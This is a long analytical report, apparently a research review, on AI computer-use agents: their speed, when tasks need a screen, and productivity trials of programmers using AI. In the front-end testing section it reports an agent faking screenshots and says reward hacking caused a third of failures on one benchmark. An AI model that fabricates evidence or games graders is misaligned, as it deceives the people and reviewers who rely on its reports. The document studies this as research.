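Some failures are slow because the agent can't judge the effect of its own actions. In one ComponentBench task, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a meter only about 100 pixels wide to 42%, which a person does with one drag. The agent kept moving it by the wrong amount until it ran out of steps, with the meter at about 28%. More than half of the failed runs that Guan and colleagues analysed ended with the agent repeating the same actions.

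### Long workflows

The comparison looks very different on longer tasks. In a latency simulation OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75, compared with a median of 96 minutes for people. At face value, Astra works 2.4 times as fast as a person and Sol 1.3 times as fast.

This reversal is plausible. A person clicks faster than a model can reply, but long office tasks also involve reading documents, comparing records and writing text, which models do quickly. An agent can also replace hundreds of clicks with a short script. The ratio of 2.4 is still only a rough estimate, for several reasons:

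- OpenAI simulated the latency, and real software and servers may respond more slowly.
- It used only the offline tasks, while the human median covers the whole benchmark.
- The human figure is a median. If OpenAI's figure is a mean, a few very long tasks could affect it much more.
- Many of Astra's 40-minute runs ended with something missing, as its partial score shows. A person who stopped at the same point would also have needed less than the full time.
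- The benchmark's simulated user can reply at once, whereas a real colleague may not.

There is better evidence that leading models now waste fewer steps, at least in some settings. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model handles situations it hasn't met before. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software surrounding the model. Fortune (2026) reports a score of 99.9% with an enhanced harness and 66% with the standard one. Efficiency on these levels also may not carry over to a spreadsheet or an old web portal.

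OpenAI also says that Astra can do many everyday tasks faster than its users. The times it reports for these tasks come from individual demonstration runs, which are weaker evidence than an average over a fixed set of tasks.

The November models are probably faster still, but OpenAI's published comparisons mostly cover cost and tokens. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results with fewer output tokens. *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*, a Chinese trade-press analysis (郑, 2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, a test of professional work, and scored 6.2 points higher. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also beat its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. None of these figures can be converted into minutes. OpenAI cut its prices at the same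 time, by 20% for ordinary tokens and 60% for cached input, so some of the fall in cost is unrelated to speed.

### What made agents faster

Developers can reduce the number of steps, the time per step or the time spent on hopeless attempts.

Batching reduces the number of steps, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0. But the ComponentBench results show that fewer steps don't save time if each one takes much longer.

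Shorter replies reduce the time per step, because a model produces its output one token after another. If writing output takes half of an agent's elapsed time, 22% fewer output tokens save 11% of the total. Shorter replies would have helped Agent S2 less, because its model spent most of each planning call processing the long request.

Prompt caching reduces the time spent reading the prompt. The server keeps its earlier processing of a request and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. According to 郑, OpenAI advises developers to leave the beginning of the prompt unchanged and add new instructions at the end. An agent's requests usually fit this pattern, because each one repeats the previous history and adds one more step. Caching should therefore remove much of the slowdown that Abhyankar and colleagues found late in a task. But if the developer edits or shortens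 the history to save space, the server has to reprocess everything after the change.

Better harnesses also speed agents up. When OpenAI released Astra, it also updated the harness, the software that connects Codex to the computer. The new model and harness together finished web tasks in the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol set-up. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the speedup came from the harness.

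Developers can also pay twice the price for OpenAI's fast mode for Astra, which is up to twice as fast. This speeds up only the model's part of the work. If the model accounts for 75% to 94% of the elapsed time, as planning and checking did for Agent S2, doubling its speed makes the whole task 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast. The benefit is smaller if the agent spends much of its time waiting for pages to load or code to compile.

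Liu and colleagues saved the most time by making their agent give up sooner. Before the test, the agent explores each program and records which procedures work and which it repeatedly fails at. When it receives a task, a small model writes the whole plan at once instead of planning again at every step. If the task depends on a procedure that failed during exploration, the agent stops and reports the problem.

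With this method, the average time fell to between 27 and 44 seconds, close to the experts' 11 to 48. Without the rule for stopping early, it was 61 to 91 seconds. The agent still solved only about 25% to 37% of the tasks. Its average is low because it does some tasks fairly quickly and abandons others almost at once, so the average doesn't show that it works as fast as an expert. Exploring each program beforehand also takes time, which is worthwhile only if people use the agent often enough.

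### Review and failed attempts

The earlier calculation of how much time a person saves left out the time spent waiting for the agent. With that included, the average elapsed time per task is *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*, where *a* is the agent's running time, *c* is the review time, *p* is the agent's chance of success and *H* is the time the task takes by hand. As before, this assumes the person redoes failed tasks by hand.

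elapsed time = *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*

human attention = *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*

The table's example has a person who needs 96 minutes, an agent that needs 40 and a review that takes ten. These are round figures based on OSWorld 2.0, and nobody has measured them together. The table also shows an agent that needs 75 minutes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's simulation.

| Agent's success rate | Elapsed time, 40-minute agent | Elapsed time, 75-minute agent | Human attention |
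|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 103 minutes | 138 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 80% | 69 minutes | 104 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 100% | 50 minutes | 85 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the agent succeeds 45% of the time, which is within the range that Astra's partial score suggests, the task takes seven minutes longer with the agent than without it, but the person spends 33 minutes less on it, a reduction of a third. The agent therefore saves time for a programmer who has unrelated work to do while it runs, but delays one who needs the result before doing anything else.

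The agent shortens the elapsed time only if *p* is greater than (*a* + *c*)/*H*, which is 52% here. It saves attention if *p* is greater than *c*/*H*, or just over 10%. Agents can therefore be worth using for background work at success rates too low to make them worth waiting for. Cutting the agent's time from 75 minutes to 40 saves 35 minutes of waiting at every success rate, but no attention.

The times improve considerably if the agent can recognise its own failures. Suppose it still succeeds 45% of the time, but when it can't do the task, it stops after ten minutes and reports that. The person then skips the review and starts work. The average elapsed time falls from 103 minutes to about 81, which is faster than doing everything by hand, and the time needing the person's attention falls from 63 minutes to 57. The early stopping in *OSExpert* could therefore be valuable even though it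 doesn't complete any more tasks. This only works if the agent reports accurately and is usually right about what it can't do.

The time saved also depends on how long a person takes to review the agent's work. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have 27 checkpoints on average, so a ten-minute review allows about 22 seconds for each. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, the agent has to succeed 73% of the time to shorten the elapsed time. At 80% success, the person then spends 49 minutes on the task, compared with 29 minutes when the review takes ten. A programmer may be able to run automatic tests in seconds, but someone checking a research report may have to go back to the original data.

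Approvals mainly add waiting. If the 40-minute agent has to ask for permission three times and the person takes 15 minutes to notice each request, the run takes 85 minutes. The person may spend only a minute on each decision, though the interruptions probably disrupt their other work too. According to OpenAI, Astra can reduce this delay in Codex by asking a question and continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but it still waits for the user before consequential decisions. OpenAI's safety checks can also pause a task until the user reviews an action, and in the API they stop the task altogether. The company acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

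Automatic review could replace some of these approvals. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks chosen because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. Adding an automatic reviewer cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score for bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%, and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. A user might accept the remaining risk when an agent edits a test page that is easy to restore, but still insist on approving every change to a live database.

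## How much programming and AI research needs a graphical interface

A coding agent with a terminal can already write programs, run them and read the results. Screen control helps only when a task includes a step that the agent can't do, or does badly, through the terminal or a programmatic interface. The time people spend on such steps limits how much of their work screen control can take over. These steps are rarer on desktop benchmarks than one would expect from the tasks, and AI research probably has fewer of them than office work.

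### Epoch AI's audit of OSWorld

One researcher at Epoch AI judged, for each of the 361 OSWorld tasks that evaluators normally use, whether an agent could do it in the terminal alone, whether scripts could replace much of the clicking, and whether the task contained a serious error. A colleague gave a second opinion on a random sample, and Epoch based its percentages on how often the two agreed.

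About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In some of these, the user explicitly asks for the command line, for example to force-quit a frozen word processor. Others, such as installing a VS Code extension, sound like they require clicking but take a single command. In another 30%, scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, the agent has to find out which file is open, but a short Python script can do the rest. Some models used scripts even when their set-up had no tool for running code.

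That leaves about 55% of tasks in which, by Epoch's judgement, an agent has to do most of the intended clicking.

The audit also found reasons to distrust small differences in OSWorld scores. About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the answer key gives a median price of 24.93, but Epoch calculated 25.27. About another 10% depend on live websites, which can change or disappear. Many instructions are ambiguous, and Epoch's two researchers disagreed about whether "align the first textbox" meant moving the box or the text inside it. The OSWorld team keeps correcting the tasks. A higher score can therefore come from better scripting, better guesses about what the user meant or easier tasks, as well as from better use of the screen.

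### The same tasks through different channels

The 55% is one team's estimate of what agents could avoid. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it by running GPT-5.5 on OSWorld twice, once with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and once without any view of the screen, using only commands and code, including code that controlled the browser. GPT-5.5 completed 79.1% of the tasks without the screen and 77.3% with it. In VS Code, the application closest to programming, it scored 82.6% without the screen and 72.7% with it.

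The agent without a screen solved 79% of the tasks, so at most 21% strictly needed a screen. The true share is probably lower. Even the agent with a screen failed 23% of the tasks, so many failures must have causes other than the lack of a screen. The gap between this and Epoch's 55% is partly due to definitions, since code that controls a browser can do much of what would otherwise require clicking.

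The difference of 1.8 points between the two versions means little, because the AI judge that graded both sometimes gave the version with the screen too little credit for recognising that a task was impossible. About 8% of OSWorld tasks are impossible by design. But the version using code needed only about half as many steps.

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) kept the screen and added 158 programmatic tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other programs. With one of these tools, an agent can install a VS Code extension in one step instead of at least four.

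*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, using 440 tasks in 18 applications. Agents using the screen could only click and type. Agents using the terminal had to use a prepared set of commands for each application and weren't allowed to write their own code to change files.

| Experiment | Model | Screen only | Other channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 77.3%, 29.0 steps | Code only: 79.1%, 14.3 steps |
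| Jia and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1%, 24.7 steps | Screen and tools: 43.3%, 20.1 steps |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3%, 40.3 steps | Screen and tools: 27.2%, 29.7 steps |
| Jia and colleagues | OpenAI o3 | 12.8%, 44.8 steps | Screen and tools: 25.2%, 32.1 steps |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 59.1%, 456 seconds | Prepared commands only: 24.3%, 254 seconds |

Tools doubled the success rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were poor at using the screen, but raised Claude 4 Sonnet's by only three points. Qwen2.5-VL, a weaker model, even took more steps with the tools than without them. The tools may suit OSWorld unusually well, because Jia and colleagues made them from the benchmark's tasks. They had o3 solve the tasks in code and turned 72 of the solutions into candidate tools, though reviewers then removed those that fitted only a single task.

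Jia and colleagues' conclusion that models use tools too little seems too strong. They base it on the "tool invocation rate", which was only 36.3% even for Claude 4 Sonnet. But the rate counts a task only if the agent solved it and also used a tool where one would help or avoided tools where none would. Claude solved 43.3% of the tasks, so its rate could not have been higher than that. It made the right choice about tools in about 84% of the tasks it solved.

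Terminal agents did as well as screen agents in the experiment by Li and colleagues but far worse in the one by Zhou and colleagues. The main reason is probably that Zhou and colleagues limited their terminal agents to prepared commands, whereas Li and colleagues let theirs write any code. The prepared commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the graders checked. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, the best terminal agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, ten points above the best screen agent. They treat this result as an upper bound because they used the graders' requirements to decide which commands to add.

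The terminal agents were faster in both settings. On 343 tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), the benchmark from which Zhou and colleagues took most of their tasks, Claude Code averaged 141 seconds in the terminal, while GPT-5.4 averaged 288 seconds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 622 seconds through the screen. However, the screen agents passed more tasks.

Models have since become better at using screens, which may be closing the gap in success rates. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested Gemini Flash models with the same operations available through a screen and through a programmatic interface. Scores differed by no more than four points and were higher with the screen in two of four tests. The tests involved tasks like finding a route through a 3D building, so the result may not apply to programming.

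### Long workflows usually need the screen somewhere

A two-minute task may need only one channel, such as the terminal, but a two-hour workflow is more likely to include a step that needs another. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 105 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. The agent issues only terminal commands, which it can also use to move the mouse or press a key, and it takes a screenshot only when it chooses to.

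With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent fully completed 27.6% of the tasks, close to the official result of 27.3%, and its partial score was five points higher. The cost per task fell from $13.90 to $4.40, or to $5.70 without OpenAI's intervening price cut. When the researchers told the agent to make changes through each application's own controls instead of changing files directly, full completion dropped to 15.5%. Direct access to files therefore helped much more on these tasks than a better way of clicking would have.

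Even so, the agent used mouse or keyboard input in 75 of its 105 attempts, though occasionally only to bring a window to the front. An agent that couldn't click might have found another way in many of these cases, but probably not in all of them.

Li and colleagues built WeaveBench's own 114 tasks so that neither channel would be enough. In one, the agent sees errors spike on a monitoring dashboard, edits the web server's configuration file and checks the dashboard again. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 1.8% of the tasks with the screen alone, 3.5% with the terminal alone and 35.1% with both. These figures can't show how common such work is, because the researchers selected the tasks for needing both. They do identify three kinds of step that require a screen:

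- The evidence exists only after the program has drawn it, as when an emoji displays wrongly.
- The program responds only to real mouse or keyboard events.
- Each adjustment depends on how the last one looks, as in matching colours or laying out a circuit board.

Other steps required the terminal, such as reading system logs, tracing a crash through memory or finding out why a database query is slow. In the best attempt at each task, the agent switched between the terminal and the graphical interface a median of 16 times.

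Logs can understate how much an agent uses the screen. On WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 often took screenshots and moved the mouse through terminal commands, although it had a separate tool for the screen. Calls to graphical tools made up 34% of its activity, but graphical actions made up 63% once Li and colleagues included those run through the terminal.

### An AI researcher's work, activity by activity

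None of these studies measures how much of an AI researcher's time goes to steps that require a graphical interface. The table is therefore a rough guide based on how the tools work and can't be converted into hours.

| Activity | Channel an agent would normally use | When it needs the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | Files and terminal | The bug shows up only in a window, or the debugger is graphical |
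| Launching and watching training runs | Terminal or programmatic interface | A cloud provider's web console has no equivalent command |
| Reading dashboards and plots | Programmatic interface for the numbers, image files for the plots | The dashboard doesn't let anyone export its data |
| Testing web front ends | Code that controls a browser, plus screenshots | The question is how the page looks or responds |
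| Using scientific or vendor software | Scripts, where the software supports them | The program has no scripting, or shows results only in its own viewer |
| Filling in internal forms | Programmatic interface, where there is one | The form exists only as a web page |

**Writing code.** Programmers usually look at code in an editor with panels and menus, but an agent can read and change the same files as text. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) tested agents that operated VS Code by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, on a benchmark with 15 kinds of programming work. These agents came close to specialised coding agents on many tasks and sometimes beat them. But the screen-based agents misread the screen and ignored many of the editor's features, and they did significantly better when they could call those features directly. These were early models, and only Claude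 performed well.

**Running experiments.** A researcher typically starts a training run with a command, and the run writes its progress to a log file. An agent can therefore monitor and restart runs without a graphical interface.

Benchmarks of AI research show that agents can attempt a large amount of research engineering without a graphical interface. *ResearchGym* (2026) has agents carry out the whole cycle of a research project in working codebases, and it includes only empirical machine-learning tasks that running code can score. METR's RE-Bench (2024) compares agents with human experts on machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster, and also scores them with a script. But the designers chose tasks that code could score, so the benchmarks don't measure what share of real research is like this. ResearchGym leaves out subjective research,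 as well as multimodal tasks, which often need special hardware and large data transfers.

**Reading plots.** An agent can look at a plot without controlling a screen. It can run a script that draws the chart and saves it as an image, then view the file. For many questions, such as whether the training loss jumped after step 10,000, it can just check the numbers.

Dashboards are harder when their data isn't available anywhere else. The best combination of model and harness passed only about 31% of WeaveBench's 13 data analysis and visualisation tasks, many of which are built around dashboards.

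**Testing front ends.** Scripts that control a browser can do more front-end testing than one might expect. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 operate websites through such scripts on the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web, and it completed 88.1% of the tasks. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, an agent that used the same model but clicked on screen coordinates completed 83.4%. On the hardest tasks, the agent using scripts scored 88.8% and the one that clicked scored 76.6%.

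A person or a model still has to check how the page looks. In WeaveBench's 15 web-development tasks, the agent typically compares a designer's mock-up with the live page, edits the code and checks whether the two now match. Claude Opus 4.7 passed two thirds of these tasks in its best harness, the software that connects a model to the screen. GPT-5.5 passed between none and about half, depending on the harness. With so few tasks, the exact figures aren't reliable, but the choice of harness clearly matters a great deal.

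Agents also faked evidence of what was on the screen. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to build a monitoring dashboard and take a screenshot of each of its three panels. It took a real screenshot of the first panel, then cropped two pieces from it and labelled them "Memory" and "p99 Latency" to pass them off as the other panels. The instructions prohibited fabricated screenshots and let agents skip any image they couldn't capture. Reward hacking of this kind accounted for 35% of failures among the three leading models, while misreading the screen accounted for less than 4%. GPT-5.5 would have passed 53.5% of the tasks if graded only on its final files, compared with 33.3% if the grader also checked what it had done. Faked screenshots could also mislead a programmer who accepts them as proof that a page works.

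**Scientific and vendor software.** According to Li and colleagues, most tasks in *ScienceBoard* (2025), a benchmark of scientific workflows, require both a graphical interface and a terminal. The benchmark covers science in general, and most AI researchers need specialised viewers less than, say, astronomers do. But programmers also have such tools, including RenderDoc, which shows how a graphics card draws each frame. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the best screen agent passed 71% of the RenderDoc tasks, compared with 17% for the best terminal agent.

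**Forms and other internal systems.** A researcher may have to request storage, register a dataset or report a fault. Many business systems offer programmatic interfaces for such jobs, but these don't cover everything. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents with a fixed list of tools used a great many tokens searching a company knowledge base because none of their tools could return the information. The success rates of terminal agents and web-browser agents differed significantly in only 7 of 18 task categories, though their costs differed in nearly all of them.

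### Will the screen-only steps go away?

Some researchers expect screen control to become marginal because developers will give software better interfaces for programs to call. *Terminal Agents Suffice* recommends programmatic access by default, with a browser only for particular kinds of task. Results from Zhou and colleagues support this view, since adding missing commands was enough to put the terminal ahead. Agents can also do some of this work themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and saved at least one program in 85% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that Lu and colleagues ran. Researchers now also study how to generate interfaces for agents from software made for people, as in *A Decade in a Day* (2026).

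The argument is especially strong for AI companies. Their engineers control much of the software they use to launch and track experiments, so if an agent keeps getting stuck on an internal web page, they can add a command for the same task, and a coding agent could probably write it.

The case for having agents use tools and commands instead of a graphical interface is weaker for software that belongs to someone else, because a customer can't make a vendor provide programmatic access to its product. More tools also aren't always better. When Jia and colleagues offered Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, instead of only those for the application in use, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Even after Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, terminal agents still had trouble with spreadsheets and web tasks.

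The case for screen control is that it could let agents do this remaining work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that many important applications have incomplete or inaccessible programmatic interfaces, and that an agent that can use a screen can reach them without anyone building a special connection. An agent that can't use a screen has to wait for a person at these steps. If it reaches a two-minute form after everyone has gone home, that can delay a whole night's experiments. On this view, the benefit of screen control depends on how often work would otherwise stop for a person.

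The 75 OSWorld 2.0 attempts that used the mouse or keyboard make this plausible, since a workflow can be almost entirely code and still include one click. But an agent that can click may still be unreliable at it, because the effect of a click depends on which window is active, whether the page has finished loading and what the program isn't showing. A programmatic call specifies exactly what it will change. Companies also deliberately reserve some approvals for people, so someone still has to decide even if an agent can press the "Approve" button.

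These two views are compatible, because one is mostly about hours of work and the other about interruptions. Steps that require a graphical interface probably take up a small share of the hours in AI research, since so much of the work runs through code, but they could cause a much larger share of the interruptions. Researchers could measure this by giving agents real projects, with and without screen control, and counting how often each agent has to stop and ask a person to do something on a screen.

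## Trials and surveys of programmers and researchers who use AI

Researchers have to time people doing their own work with and without AI to find out whether it still saves time after counting the time spent writing instructions and checking results. METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind in early 2025, and the programmers were slower with AI. The tools have changed too much since then for the result to describe current ones, but it is still the clearest evidence of how badly people can judge their own speedup.

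### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The study covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent can edit files and run terminal commands.

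The developers had to define their tasks before the coin flip, so AI couldn't make them look more productive just by producing longer code or splitting one job into several, as it can in studies that count lines or submissions.

The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a task speedup of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. Although the developers misjudged how much AI would help, they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest.

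Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI could help them little, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors rely on. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They were also too optimistic about AI, so they presumably kept using it where it didn't help.

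The researchers also labelled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. When the developers could use AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and 9% reviewing or cleaning up its output. Taken at face value, these figures mean an AI that replied instantly would have reduced the slowdown only from 19% to about 14%.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and these were experts working on mature projects with strict standards. The researchers warn that AI could still have sped up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a task correctly but left out documentation, tests or formatting that the projects required. More reliable agents could therefore have reversed the result fairly quickly.

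Earlier company trials of an even older tool had better results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments with 4,867 developers, some of whom received an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which fits METR's finding that experts had little to gain. But these trials counted completed tasks, while METR timed tasks fixed in advance, so the results aren't directly comparable.

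### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

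METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

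Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change its result a lot. Suppose a developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI. AI cuts one 20-hour task to two hours and the other 80 hours of work by 5%, to 76. The total falls to 78 hours, a saving of 22%. If the developer kept the 20-hour task out of the trial, the trial would measure a saving of only 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, and about 20% under assumptions chosen to give a high figure. Selection could therefore explain much of the difference between the trial's results and what developers say, though even the higher estimate is less than a doubling of speed.

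Developers often work on something else while an agent runs in the background, and some participants told METR that this made it hard to report how long a task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but acknowledges that this kind of trial has become unreliable. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. The last option would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

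### Value and speed

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, other researchers and founders. They answered one question about speed and three about the value of their work to themselves, their team or their managers. For example, they estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

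The median answer for speed was three times as fast. For value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question. On one value question, respondents recalled 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project, so the researcher would never have made it without AI.

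Such tasks can greatly inflate reported speedups. METR gives the example of an academic who makes a small website 30 times as fast with AI. The academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on the website and does everything else at the usual pace. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But the week produced no extra value if the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, and 10% more value if it is worth eight.

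Value is a much closer measure of researcher uplift than speed is, because only useful output counts towards uplift. METR recommends that AI companies ask their own staff about value and also ask managers, who may judge it more soberly.

METR also doubts the value figures, especially the largest. It examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't match what it knows agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thinks this raised the quantity of output more than its value. It couldn't judge the remaining two.

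METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate, possibly too much. AI may also be less useful for their work.

The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the respondents regularly use Claude Code. People who have thought a lot about AI, or have unusual views about it, may have been more willing to finish a long survey.

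### Why the trials and the survey disagree

The table converts METR's results into one measure, people's speed with AI divided by their speed without it. A figure below one means that AI slows them down.

| Period and group | Kind of evidence | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | Timed tasks | 0.84 |
| Early 2025, the same developers | Their estimate afterwards | 1.25 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | Timed tasks | 1.22 |
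| Late 2025, new developers | Timed tasks | 1.04 |
| Early 2026, 349 technical workers | Survey, speed | 3 |
| Early 2026, 349 technical workers | Survey, value | 1.4 to 2 |

Only the first two rows directly compare what people believed with what was measured, because they cover the same people and the same tasks. Correcting the 2026 survey by the difference between those rows would be a mistake, because the error could have grown or shrunk as the tools improved, and the survey covers different people doing a much wider range of work.

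The other differences have several causes. The late-2025 trial omits tasks on which AI helps most, while the survey's speed question includes tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy. The survey is also a few months newer. The gain in speed for people like these in early 2026 was probably larger than the trial's estimates and smaller than threefold, but this evidence is not enough to narrow the range much further.

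Self-reports can also change for reasons that have little to do with the tools. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes the annual developer survey by Atlassian, which makes project management software. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in one year. AI tools didn't get worse in that time, so the survey probably reached different people, or developers had started to count the time they spend correcting AI's output. METR's respondents, by contrast, thought their gains had grown over roughly the same period.

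### Agents in the terminal at Microsoft

Company records avoid some of these problems, since nobody has to estimate anything or give up AI for a trial. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used such records to study Microsoft's introduction of two agents that work in the terminal, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They counted merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submitted for review and that were then added to the shared code.

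The researchers estimated how many pull requests engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026 would have merged without it, based on colleagues who never used one. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain fell from 29% in February to 20% in March and April, but this drop could be due to chance. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected.

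These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is roughly what terminal agents added beyond older AI tools. But the engineers chose to adopt the agents, and some may have done so because they were about to start a lot of coding.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. In weeks with three days of agent use, engineers merged 15% more pull requests than in weeks with none, and in weeks with five or more days, they merged 50% more. The researchers rightly treat this as a correlation. An engineer who spends a week on leave or in meetings uses the agents little and also merges little code, even if the agents have no effect.

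One senior developer said a coding assignment often took five to ten clarifying prompts, plus several more to report errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes, so the clarifications alone took between 50 minutes and two and a half hours. The developer didn't mind, because "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task", such as reviewing a colleague's code.

### More code than finished software

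In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They distinguished tools that complete code as a person types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately.

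Developers who had adopted only code completion made 40% more commits (saved sets of changes). The increase was 140% for those who had also adopted interactive agents, and 180% for those who had adopted unattended agents as well. Unattended agents thus added about 17% to the commits made with the other tools (2.8 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 1.17). These counts include commits that the agents made themselves.

Much less of the gain reached users. Developers with all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as much code but published only 30% more releases (finished versions of a program). More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

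In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern in records from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers submitted 23% more pull requests, but the number of completed work items and projects didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code review seems to have delayed the work, since reviews took longer, more of the code needed revision and reviewers left more comments.

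Counting finished items could miss some of the benefit. A team that releases software once a month might put twice as many features into each release without releasing more often. Chen and Stratton checked for something like this by using machine learning to predict how long each work item would take an engineer, and found that the items hadn't become larger. Their estimates also average over whole firms, including engineers who never used the agents, so the effect on users is probably greater.

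### A trial with researchers

The only large randomised trial of coding agents in research so far involves social scientists. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 researchers who didn't yet use coding agents received two months of free access to Claude Code, starting in March 2026. By the six-month survey, this group had begun 14% more empirical projects than researchers without free access, but its output of papers was not significantly higher. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports an estimated increase in papers of 3.5%, with an interval from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more.

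The three studies with measures of both early and finished work all show larger gains in the former.

| Study | Early stage of the work | Finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, all three kinds of tool | 150% more pull requests | 30% more releases |
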